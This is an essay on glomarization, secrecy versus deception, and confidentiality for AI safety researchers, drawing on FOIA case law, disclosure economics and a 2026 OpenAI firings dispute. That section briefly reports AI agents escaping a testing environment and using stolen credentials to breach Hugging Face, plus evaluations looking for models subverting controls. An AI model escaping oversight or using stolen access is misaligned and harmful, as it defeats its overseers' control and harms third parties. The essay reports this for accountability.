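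Any straight answer about the project would have helped the Soviet Union. David Sharp, who worked on it, explains in Radiolab's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2019) that if the CIA had admitted learning nothing about the missiles, the Soviets could have stopped worrying about their warheads. Claiming to have learned something would have been a lie. A CIA lawyer who uses the pseudonym Walt Logan took about half an hour to draft a reply saying that the agency could "neither confirm nor deny" that the information existed, but that if it did exist, it would be classified. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from OGIS, the office that mediates disputes over such requests, shows that the phrase was already in use in 1911, when a railway company gave the same reply to the *Boston Globe*.

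Phillippi sued, and the CIA did less well than the phrase's later fame suggests. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that an agency might sometimes have to refuse even to say whether records existed, which Phillippi didn't dispute. But the judges overturned the ruling in the CIA's favour because the lower court had relied on two sealed affidavits that she had no chance to challenge. They told the CIA to explain its refusal publicly first, in as much detail as it could.

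By then the government had already given away part of the secret by disclosing in a Los Angeles tax case that it owned the ship. In May 1977 the new Carter administration abandoned the original Glomar response, which had lasted about two years. The D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. C.I.A.* (1981) recounts that the CIA acknowledged 154 documents, released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld four. The court let the CIA keep the withheld material secret.

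### What US law allows

An agency normally has to admit that it holds a record before withholding it. The courts make an exception when admitting or denying this would cause a kind of harm that the Act's exemptions are meant to prevent.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2025), a privacy group had asked six agencies for records about the surveillance of 48 current and former members of Congress's intelligence committees. The National Security Agency (NSA) explained that if it said it had no records on Persons A and B but refused to answer about Person C, everyone would suspect that C was a target or had been in touch with one. A and B would also know that their communications were safe. The court upheld the refusals and confirmed that agencies needn't search their files before refusing, since they couldn't report what they found.

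Refusing to confirm or deny protects private individuals for the same reason. If the police denied having a file on most people and declined to comment on the rest, anyone could work out who had been under investigation. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *We FOIA’d every federal agency for their ‘Glomar’ responses*, counted more than 5,000 Glomar responses in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Just over half came from the NSA, and most of the others cited privacy or law enforcement. The true total is higher, because the FBI refused to provide figures and the CIA hadn't provided any.

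A requester can defeat a refusal by showing that the government has officially acknowledged what it refuses to admit. The acknowledgement has to be public and documented, match the information requested, and be at least as specific as the request. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the CIA had refused to say whether it had any records about drone strikes. But President Obama had discussed the strikes in a live online video, and the CIA's director had publicly praised their precision. The court declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible."

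A vague remark doesn't count as official confirmation, even from a president. In 2017 Donald Trump tweeted that *The Washington Post* had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". Journalists argued that this confirmed the payments, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Leopold v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021) that the tweet had several plausible meanings and didn't mention the CIA. Leaks and press speculation don't count either, even if many people believe them.

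The law can therefore protect an agency's refusal to confirm something that every newspaper reader already believes. The refusal can still be useful, for instance if a foreign government would have to respond to an official statement but can ignore a rumour. However, the court's test doesn't measure how much a listener learns from the refusal.

The rule's future is uncertain. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that judges had largely created it, and in October 2025 the Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability (2025) told the Supreme Court that it planned to ask whether the Act allows such refusals at all.

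### How much a refusal reveals

Suppose the researcher at the dinner always refuses to answer when an unreleased model has failed a test. When none has, she refuses 5% of the time and otherwise says that none has failed. Before asking, the guest thinks there is a 10% chance of a failure. Over 1,000 such dinners, the researcher would refuse at all 100 where a model had failed and at 45 of the other 900. Of those 145 refusals, 100 would hide a failure, so a refusal should raise the guest's estimate from 10% to about 69%.

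In general, let *p* be the chance of a secret before the question, and *r* the chance that she refuses when she has nothing to hide. She refuses whenever there is a secret, which happens with probability *p*, and in a fraction *r* of the remaining cases, which adds (1 − *p*)*r*. The chance of a secret after a refusal is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

| How often she refuses with nothing to hide | Chance of a secret after a refusal | How often the guest gets an answer |
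|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 5% | 69% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 18% | 45% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

A refusal multiplies the odds that she has a secret by 1/*r*. That factor is 20 if she refuses 5% of the time when she has no secret, two if she refuses half the time, and one if she always refuses. Only always refusing, known as consistent glomarization, reveals nothing, but it also means the guest never gets an answer.

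Even then, the guest has to know that she always refuses. If he wrongly believes that she refuses only 5% of the time when she has nothing to hide, he will still arrive at 69%, and she will look guilty on nights when every model has passed. She can prevent this by explaining her policy before anyone asks. OGIS notes that the CIA lists on its website ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny having records.

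A consistent refusal can't reassure anyone either. If the guest has heard rumours and thinks a failure is 60% likely, he will still think so after the refusal.

Refusing at random works less well when people can ask again. Suppose the guest asks every month, and the researcher refuses whenever she has a secret, which would last for months, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to answer. One refusal raises his estimate of the chance that she has a secret from 10% to 18%, and each further refusal doubles the odds again. After five in a row, he should put the chance at about 78%. She could avoid this by tossing the coin once and sticking to the result, but if it came up "answer", as it would half the time, she would have to keep answering every month, even after a model failed.

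The Jersey OIC's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* tells public bodies to refuse every time they receive a certain type of request, whether or not they hold the information. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither confirm nor deny* (2017) warns that if an authority denies holding information once and refuses to confirm or deny the next time, people may conclude that it has since obtained the information.

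### Why people with good news speak up

Refusing consistently is hard because people with nothing to hide usually want to say so. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this can force almost everyone to disclose.

Suppose 100 AI labs run the same safety test, and their scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100. Each lab can publish its score or keep quiet, and customers can check any published score. If every lab kept quiet, customers would assume a score of about 50 for each, so the labs that did better would gain by publishing. The average score among the silent labs would then be about 25, so any lab above 25 would want to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until customers assumed that any lab still silent had done about as badly as possible.

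The process can stop early for several reasons. One is that customers may not know whether a lab has a score. If half the labs never ran the test and can't prove it, a lab with a poor score can hide among them. Unravelling then stops at about 41, which is also the average score customers should expect from a silent lab. (This counts an untested lab as an average one, at 50.)

Publishing may also be expensive. If publishing costs a lab as much as it would gain from ten extra points, labs scoring below about 20 will keep quiet. If customers can't check the scores, bad labs can publish false ones, and a published score no longer proves anything. Customers also have to notice the silence and draw the right conclusion, and in experiments on disclosure many people don't. Finally, a contract or law can forbid all labs to publish, whatever their results.

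That last condition matters most for a lab's secrets. In a month when every model has passed, the researcher would like to tell the guest, and her employer might be glad if she did. But telling him would make her refusal more revealing in a month when a model fails. A confidentiality agreement can prevent this only if it covers good results as strictly as bad ones and she keeps to it.

### How silence gave away a bomb programme

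In *Leopold*, the D.C. Circuit compared the reasoning behind Glomar responses to a clue in a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog did nothing on the night a racehorse disappeared, so Holmes concluded that the dog knew the thief.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference about nuclear weapons. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched Western physics journals in a library in Voronezh for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American researchers on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb programme. Flyorov was right about the silence, since American physicists had begun holding back papers on fission in 1940. The Soviet government was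 also getting reports on the British and American work from its spies.

The silence was revealing because physicists with nothing to hide publish their results. If Flyorov began with a 10% suspicion, and thought there was a 5% chance that all these people would have gone quiet for some other reason, such as moving to radar research, his suspicion should have risen to 69%, as the dinner guest's did. One physicist's silence would have been much weaker evidence. People who publish a canary, a standing public statement that they are under no secret restriction, rely on the same inference deliberately, since others can notice when the statement disappears.

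The Americans could have hidden the gap better by continuing to print harmless papers on fission. But if they had chosen those papers to suggest that research was going on as usual, they would have been misleading readers, not just withholding information.

### Whether anyone can refuse consistently

Yudkowsky thinks nobody can consistently refuse to confirm or deny things on every subject, because there are too many possible situations in which he would have something to hide. Other rationalists have tried to find a policy that people could follow in practice.

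*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* suggests an "either-or" answer. For example, a man who is asked whether he got to sleep early replies that either he did or he would rather not say what he was doing. If he always answers this way when he did sleep early, he can give the same answer on nights he wants to keep private. Friends could even agree to treat every such statement as if it ended with "or I would rather not say."

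The either-or answer tells a friend more than a flat refusal would. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that he slept early, a 15% chance that he stayed up late and wouldn't mind saying so, and a 5% chance that he wants to hide what he did. His answer rules out the 15%, which leaves a 94% chance that he slept early and a 6% chance that he is hiding something. The odds between those two are still 16 to 1, as they would be if he followed meta-honesty and sometimes lied by saying "I slept early," but the either-or answer is true in both cases. The drawback is that he has to give this odd-sounding answer even when he slept early.

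The post also suggests rolling a hundred-sided die each morning and announcing that you may lie about the previous day if it came up 1 or if you have something to hide. This sounds more natural, since you can simply answer "I did sleep early, thanks for asking." But one commenter pointed out that even someone who never lied under this policy would give people less reason to believe him. The policy also gives little cover to someone caught lying. If he has something to hide on 1% of days and lies then, and also lies whenever he rolls a 1, he will have told about half the lies his friends catch to hide something.

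*Glomarization FAQ* (2023) defends a broader policy: refusing to answer any question if one of the possible answers, if true, is something you would want to conceal. The writer imagines having committed only one crime, urinating in public with a bag over his head. If he denies murder, robbery and drug dealing but refuses to answer about public urination, the police will know he did it. So he has to refuse to answer about the other crimes too. He also has to start refusing before he has anything to hide, because otherwise the police could date his first crime by his first refusal.

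He posted the FAQ partly so he could later prove that the policy predated whatever people were asking about. He would rather refuse to answer than lie, because he wants people to be able to trust his promises.

The writer admits that he can't follow the rule strictly. When someone asks what he did today, he usually tells them, even though the true answer could have been "I stole your car". He decides by comparing how much the truth would harm him if it were bad with how much he would gain by telling it if it were harmless. He refuses to answer the police because he thinks the possible harm is greater. If he won a million-dollar lottery that was closed to Canadians, he would give his address wherever he lived. He would lose only a little privacy by admitting that he lived in Canada, far less than he would gain by answering if he lived anywhere else.

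He also considers refusing at random. If he robbed banks on 1% of days, he thinks he could hide this by refusing on 2% of days, or on 10% to be extra safe. But by the formula, if he refused on 2% of days, each refusal would raise a detective's suspicion from 1% to 50%, and if he refused on 10%, it would raise it to 10%. To keep the detective's estimate down to 2%, the writer would have to refuse on half of all days.

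In a 2024 addendum, he says that following through matters more than thinking up ideal answers to strange situations. He had sometimes got caught up in a conversation and told the truth. He now thinks he should be more willing to say, "Oops, I should have been Glomarizing earlier."

The two sides now disagree only about how many subjects a person can refuse to confirm or deny anything about before the refusals become too burdensome. Yudkowsky already accepts consistent refusals on narrow subjects, and the FAQ, by allowing exceptions, largely concedes his point that nobody can refuse to answer questions on every subject.

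### What refusing costs

Refusing to confirm or deny can do serious damage to friendships. Even *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* describes someone who refused all the time as "a terrible friend". Commenters added that formal refusals offend people who don't know the custom and invite gossip and further questions. One thought it was probably better never to glomarize. Another said that a friend's outright lie about what they were doing one evening had helped to end the friendship. An agreed way of refusing might have prevented this, but the commenter would also have valued the friendship less with such a rule.

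People already have gentler ways to refuse. One commenter's wife was early in her pregnancy when a friend at a wedding noticed that she wasn't having her usual drink and asked whether she was pregnant. She smiled, said "yep" and took a sip of beer. The friend took this as a joke and concluded that she probably wasn't pregnant, but didn't feel betrayed later. This is kinder than a formal refusal but close to misleading, since the sip seems to have been meant to deflect the friend's suspicion.

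Another commenter argued that refusals are mostly useful between people who are not close, where one has power over the other. The aim there is often deniability, so that even a questioner who is fairly sure of the answer has no proof to act on. This fits the researcher whose manager wants to know which colleague went to a regulator. The manager may already suspect someone, but disciplining that person is harder if nobody will confirm it.

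When institutions refuse to confirm or deny, part of the burden falls on the public. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union told Radiolab that a Glomar response means two years in court before anyone can argue about whether the government may withhold the records. The replies can also alarm individuals. When the journalist Jeff Larson asked the NSA for its records of his phone calls, which he thought would mostly be calls to his wife, the agency refused to say whether it had any. His wife phoned him in a panic when the envelope arrived. If everyone who asked got the same letter, it revealed nothing about him, but she had no way of knowing that.

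Officials can also abuse a refusal to confirm or deny by giving reporters their own version anonymously. The reporter Dina Temple-Raston said the government would turn down a request about drones one day and invite reporters to a conference call about drones the next, on condition that they didn't name the speakers. A lab would be doing much the same if its press office refused to discuss unreleased models while its executives privately told reporters how powerful those models were.

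### A policy for a lab researcher

The researcher's refusals need to cover a subject broad enough that she usually has nothing to hide when she refuses, but narrow enough that she can still have a normal conversation. She might tell people, "I never discuss unreleased models, even when the news is good. That includes whether we have any, what they can do, how they did on tests and when they're coming out."

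The policy has to cover a whole subject, not just certain results. If she refused to comment only when her team had found dangerous capabilities, and answered "no" when it hadn't, every refusal would confirm that it had. Under a policy that covers the whole subject, she also has to stop saying that the model passed the bioweapons test with room to spare, even when it has passed every other test.

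Rumours are harder to handle, because if she denies the false ones and declines to comment on the true ones, reporters can find out which are true by asking her about each. So she has to decline to comment on false rumours too, even those that make her lab look worse than it is.

Her colleagues need to follow the same policy. Suppose one in five would tell a friend when the tests had all gone well, and the guest asks five of them separately. If the tests had all gone well, the chance that all five would refuse to say would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So if all five refuse, he should raise his estimate of the chance of a failure from 10% to about 25%.

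A workable policy would cover these questions:

- whether the lab has an unreleased model, and when it will release it
- what such a model can do and how it did on any test, good or bad
- security flaws that nobody has fixed yet
- which colleagues have objected to a release or spoken to a regulator

It would leave her free to discuss released models and published results, say how dangerous she thinks AI is in general, and explain when she would lie. It also shouldn't cover whether a published safety report leaves something out, because readers need to know that to judge how far to rely on the report.

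A refusal to confirm something protects nothing once the lab has officially announced it. After OpenAI's announcement about Astra, its staff could confirm that the model had reached the "critical" threshold while still refusing to discuss other models. The December 2026 statement on cryptography similarly left its signatories free to admit that the weaknesses existed but not to explain them. US agencies also split requests this way, confirming the records they have acknowledged while refusing to say whether there are others. After a leak, however, the researcher can go on refusing, because her confirmation would tell people more than the leak did.

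The policy's main danger is that it protects secrets people ought to know just as well as it protects others. If a test suggested that a model could soon do serious harm, a perfectly consistent refusal would give the guest no hint of it. The researcher therefore also needs someone outside the lab, such as a regulator, whom she is free to answer directly.

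## Is keeping a secret different from deceiving, for a safety researcher?

A researcher who tells everyone that she never discusses unreleased models has said nothing false. But she still leaves a dinner guest unaware that a model failed, just as she would have by lying to him.

### What a secret leaves intact

The two cases differ in what he can do next. Suppose he runs a hospital's computer systems. If the researcher refuses to answer, he has too little to reason from, but he knows she is withholding something, so he can ask somebody else or prepare for the worst. If she falsely says the model passed, he may put off an expensive security upgrade. His reasoning would be sound, but she would have led him to the conclusion she wanted by giving him a false premise.

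The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote one book about secrecy and another about deception. In *Lying* (1978), she calls deceit and violence "the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings", because both can make people act against their will. She therefore starts with a presumption against every lie. To overcome it, liars need reasons that they could state in public and that reasonable people would accept. Bok also asks liars to imagine being the person they deceive, since they tend to exaggerate the good a lie will do and overlook the harm.

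In *Secrets* (1982), Bok defines secrecy as intentional concealment, which covers a diary and a secret ballot as well as a conspiracy. People need some control over what others know about them to make plans and have private lives, so she doesn't think every secret needs a defence the way every lie does.

Bok is much less lenient towards powerful institutions, which she expects to justify their secrets. On this view, a researcher can keep her medical history private without giving a reason, but her lab needs a good reason to hide that its model can hack into hospitals. Bok also warns that secrecy damages the judgement of the people who practise it, because it shields their plans from criticism.

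### When misleading or silence is as bad as lying

On Bok's broad definition of lying, the researcher's true sentence about the bioweapons test is no better than "It passed everything." The philosopher Jennifer Saul reaches a similar conclusion in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), though she distinguishes lying from misleading. In one of her examples, a woman with a deadly peanut allergy asks whether there are peanuts in her dinner. The cook has used peanut oil, which he knows could kill her, and truthfully answers that he didn't put in any peanuts. It is hard to think better of him for avoiding a lie.

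People who defend misleading others point out that the hearer draws the false conclusion herself and so shares responsibility for it. Saul replies that a victim's share of responsibility doesn't reduce the wrongdoer's. For example, a burglar is just as guilty if the homeowner left a window open.

She allows for special settings, such as a courtroom, where the lawyers' job is to ask follow-up questions. She thinks misleading often seems better than lying because someone who takes the trouble to find a true sentence may be trying to behave well, even if they are wrong to think it makes a difference. So the researcher who mentions the bioweapons test may be more scrupulous than one who lies, but the guest is no better off.

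Saul's argument is about misleading statements, so it doesn't show that a refusal is as bad as a lie. Silence can still deceive, though. Thomas Carson thinks withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Suppose a government pays an evaluator to report any dangerous capabilities she finds. She runs ten tests, the model fails one, and her report describes only the other nine. The official who reads it will conclude that she found nothing serious. She has deceived him, although every sentence in the report is true and he never asked about the tenth test.

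The dinner guest isn't entitled to a full account, so if she tells him about her holiday and doesn't mention the test, she is only keeping a secret. The same silence can be honest towards one person and deceptive towards another, depending on what each is entitled to expect. She can also change what the official expects by writing "This report omits one test". He may be angry, but he won't think the report is complete.

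### The onion test

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, built a general rule on this idea and called it the onion test. In a 2022 post, Messinger and Critch wrote that a person or organisation passes if each layer "hides but does not mislead about the information hidden within." People who get to know you better, or rise higher in your organisation, may learn new things, but the kinds of things they learn shouldn't shock them.

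The post gives two examples that pass and two that fail:

| What outsiders hear | What they later find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I usually treat my health information as private." | The speaker has gout and diabetes. | Pass |
| The same sentence | The speaker runs a cocaine dealership. | Fail |
| A request to take notes on a conversation | A group chat in which the note-taker mocked every point to 12 people | Fail |
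| The same request, plus a warning that the note-taker wants to share unfiltered thoughts with colleagues | A note to colleagues that the other person seems overconfident | Pass |

In the last example, the other person might still be hurt if he read the note, but he had agreed to something of that kind. The test doesn't require people to reveal what they are hiding, or to hide only pleasant things.

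Critch thinks people and institutions fail the test unintentionally. They gradually stop showing strangers whatever might cause offence, and the unpleasant material builds up underneath. His remedy is to indicate in the outer layer what is being kept private. For example, someone who says she keeps her health private stops others from assuming she is well just because she never mentions being ill. He admits that doing this without alarming people takes work. He began using the model in 2008 and reports that he has not told a lie since.

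Chana Messinger uses it more modestly, as a check on what she has already said. She asks what people would be shocked to discover and how she can prevent the shock. This check is harder to pass than it looks. If the researcher at the dinner says "I never discuss unreleased models," the guest would be prepared to learn that one of them had failed a test, but not that one had already broken into another company's servers, because he would have assumed she meant test scores and release dates.

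Readers doubted that the test could settle such cases, since it depends on what people already consider normal. One thought the cocaine example was poor because everybody expects criminals to hide their crimes, and suggested instead someone who hides a sexually transmitted disease from partners. Another asked about a gay man in a country that punishes gay sex. His neighbours might be shocked to learn about his private life, but it seems wrong to call him dishonest for not warning them. The same reader also warned that if outsiders are cynical enough to expect lies and cover-ups, an organisation could pass the test while lying to them, and say that they should have known what to expect.

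Messinger and Critch accept part of this in the post, saying that nobody would need to mention a mocking group chat if such chats were normal. The definition also blocks the worst case, since a layer that contains lies misleads people whether or not they expect it to. But the test is little help when two groups disagree about what is normal. Employees of a lab may think it obvious that the company has unreleased models far stronger than its public ones, while a legislator is shocked to learn this. To pass the test, the lab would have to go by the legislator's expectations, because its own staff are the least likely to be surprised.

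The other objection is that admitting you have a secret can give some of it away. If Alice asks whether you have plans for her birthday, you can say that you do but can't tell her more, which passes the test but may spoil the surprise. As one commenter remarked, half of a secret can be the fact that there is one. Messinger concedes the point and guesses that refusing to confirm or deny is sometimes not enough, and that people who concentrate on integrity without being very skilled at it may reveal secrets they wanted to hide.

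A broad signpost reduces the problem. When a reader asked how to apply the test to infohazards, someone replied that you could tell people you withhold whatever you think would do harm if widely known. Another commenter found this arrogant and said it gives people no idea what the hidden information is like. A signpost has to be vague enough to protect the secret but specific enough that people aren't shocked later, and for some secrets no wording will achieve both. A lab could say in January that it sometimes finds security flaws and reports them privately before telling the public. It could then keep quiet about a particular flaw in June and still pass the test. If it first announced the policy in June, people would guess that it had just found a flaw.

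### Two organisations that announced their secrecy

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, publicly announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave the reasons in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He worried that ideas meant to make AI safer might also help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to think freely, without asking at every step whether an idea was safe to publish or how to explain it to outsiders. MIRI continued to publish some of its older theoretical work.

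The policy passes the onion test fairly well, because Soares told outsiders what kind of thing MIRI was hiding and why. It also resembles consistent glomarization, because MIRI withheld results by default, so nobody could infer from its silence that it had found something dangerous.

MIRI's secrecy also meant that nobody could infer it had found anything. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer whose yearly surveys helped donors choose between AI safety organisations, complained that the policy made MIRI's work hard to assess. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new research had largely failed, in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. Donors in 2019 knew they couldn't see the research, so MIRI hadn't deceived them. But they couldn't tell whether it was succeeding or failing, and outside critics couldn't point out what was going wrong.

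Secrecy also affected the staff. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, wrote in 2021 that she and other researchers had been told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to ask an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. This is a sensible way to hide a project's existence, but it deprives researchers of the colleagues most able to correct them. Taylor thought the secrecy added to the isolation and fear that she and other staff felt. Others who knew the organisation disputed parts of her account. Her experience is evidence about secrecy at MIRI, but she left before the 2018 announcement, so it doesn't show what effect announcing the secrecy had.

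Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal infohazard policy in July 2022. The policy's main purpose was to stop the company's own discoveries from speeding up the development of powerful AI. Staff had to treat information as secret (for named individuals), private (for a defined group) or public (for anyone). Publishing the policy gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to. It also made it easier for people at other organisations to share ideas with Conjecture's staff, since they could see how the staff would handle them.

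Outsiders could read the rules but couldn't check how Conjecture applied them. When the company outlined its main research plan, cognitive emulation, in 2023, it gave few technical details. Readers couldn't tell whether it was withholding dangerous details or hadn't worked them out yet. A company with nothing to show has an obvious motive to let people assume its best work is too dangerous to publish. An independent reviewer sworn to confidentiality could have looked at either organisation's secret work and told donors whether it was any good.

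### Keeping a confidence or warning others

Both organisations wrote rules for their own secrets. A researcher faces a harder choice when the secret belongs to someone else and she thinks outsiders need to know it.

A murder in California helped define the limits of professional confidentiality. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins" and ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens.

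Bok takes a similar view in *Secrets*. A promise of silence gives someone a new reason to keep a secret, but it can't oblige them to stand by while others come to serious harm. Bok thinks that because confidentiality exists to protect people, it can't justify secrecy that endangers them.

A safety researcher can rarely identify a specific person to warn, as the therapist in the Tarasoff case could. She may believe that there is a 5% chance that a model will cause a disaster in the next two years, while her manager, who has seen the same tests, puts it at 0.1%. She also has the bias that Yudkowsky described, since it is flattering to think that you must break a promise to save the world. By Christiano's test, she should ask what the lab would have told her if it had known that she would pass this on. If it would have told her nothing, then labs will soon stop showing worrying results to researchers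 who leak whenever they are worried.

The same test counts against a policy of never speaking. If a lab's managers know that no employee will ever warn anyone, whatever they find, the managers have less reason to be careful, and outsiders have less reason to be reassured by the presence of safety researchers. The most defensible policy is probably one that a researcher could announce when she takes the job. She could say that she will keep the lab's secrets, will raise any serious danger inside the company first, and will go to a regulator if that fails. She would tell the regulator only what it needs to act. The lab could then take her policy into account when deciding what to show her.

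Sharing secrets with an outside evaluator is harder to classify. The evaluator may understand the danger better than a regulator, and the lab may have invited it in. But the evaluator has no legal authority, and the lab may have agreed to share only some things with it.

### The OpenAI firings

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in for six days to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Another colleague, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

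OpenAI fired all three around the end of September. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October, reporting that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had not named the organisation and that nobody had publicly established what the information was. Bloomberg had reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

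On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny being the source of a September article in *The Information* about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and point out that the article undermined their own work. In the letter and in posts on X, each described the reason OpenAI had given.

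| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak of intellectual property | He never shared any, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. |
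| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. |

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports OpenAI's response the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that it gave no specific reasons and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In its fullest reply, reported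 in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

The two sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and that its stated reason was how they handled information. They disagree about whether anyone broke a rule, and partly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while Korbak and colleagues reply that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing its policies for it as it went along. Both could be right if the general rules about documents were clear but the rules about what to tell METR were not. Outsiders don't know what the three shared, so they can't say whether the three broke a confidence, let alone whether they had a good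 reason to.

OpenAI's explanation also does badly on the onion test. "Mishandled sensitive information" could describe clicking on the wrong email or giving away the design of a new model, and a reader who imagined one would be shocked to discover the other. The company may have good reasons for saying so little in public, since describing the information could reveal it and employers often avoid discussing dismissals. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company told him nothing specific in private either, and those reasons don't explain that. Balesni has invited the company to send its concerns to the three directly.

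Critics treated the case as retaliation. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) complains that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. But a company can invite evaluators and still decide who tells them what, just as a hospital can admit inspectors without letting every nurse hand them patients' files. The complaint would be fair if the three had kept to the terms on which OpenAI invited METR, but whether they did is disputed.

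The law probably doesn't protect them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that covered sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this didn't make the firings right, and that he would withhold judgement until he knew what had happened.

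Whatever the three did, their former colleagues may now be more afraid to talk. The letter describes this as the authors' main concern, and OpenAI seems to have seen the risk, since a research leader assured staff in a memo that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Fear would make the staff's silence less reassuring to outsiders. Suppose five employees know of a serious danger, and each independently has a 40% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears nothing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If fear reduces each employee's chance of mentioning it to 10%, the chance that the evaluator hears nothing rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

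The three also feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to drop METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI didn't drop METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff will assess its safety work from inside. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the company has delivered much less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having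 a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

An employee with a concern now at least knows where one line is, which Korbak says he did his best to work out for himself. The public can also learn about such limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can therefore keep OpenAI's secrets and still tell readers what it was not allowed to examine.

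## How do people react to lies, evasions and silence in experiments?

Readers who learn what OpenAI kept off limits might trust Apollo's findings more because Apollo was candid, or they might assume that OpenAI is hiding something terrible. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on reactions like these. Participants judged doctors, job applicants, negotiators and the US government, not AI labs, and some of the results apply to safety work much better than others.

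### When listeners prefer a kind lie to silence

*The surprising costs of silence* (2018) reports seven experiments with 3,883 people, including cancer doctors and their patients, on medical conversations, layoffs and games played for money. People with something to tell often thought that leaving it out was more ethical than telling a kind lie, while the people they were talking to often thought the kind lie was more ethical.

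The paper's explanation is that each side thinks mainly of itself. The speaker can stay silent to avoid the guilt of breaking a rule against lying. The listener cares whether the deception helps or harms him, and may prefer a comforting falsehood to no answer. Emma Levine, a University of Chicago researcher who also worked on the experiments by Huppert and colleagues, says in Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie* that a silence the speaker sees as a compromise can frighten the listener. A patient who asks how long he has to live and gets no reply may well imagine the worst.

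Other people approve of kind lies too. The news service Science in Poland describes a study in which nearly 900 Americans read about people giving feedback to two cooks whose dishes had failed. The participants rated those who lied to spare a cook's feelings as more moral than those who told the blunt truth.

But Medical Xpress' *Children, as well as adults, are more lenient towards 'lies of omission'* (2021) reports research at Kobe University in which children and adults judged someone who deceived by staying silent more leniently than someone who told a lie. The participants were judging characters in a story and weren't harmed by the silence themselves, which may explain their leniency.

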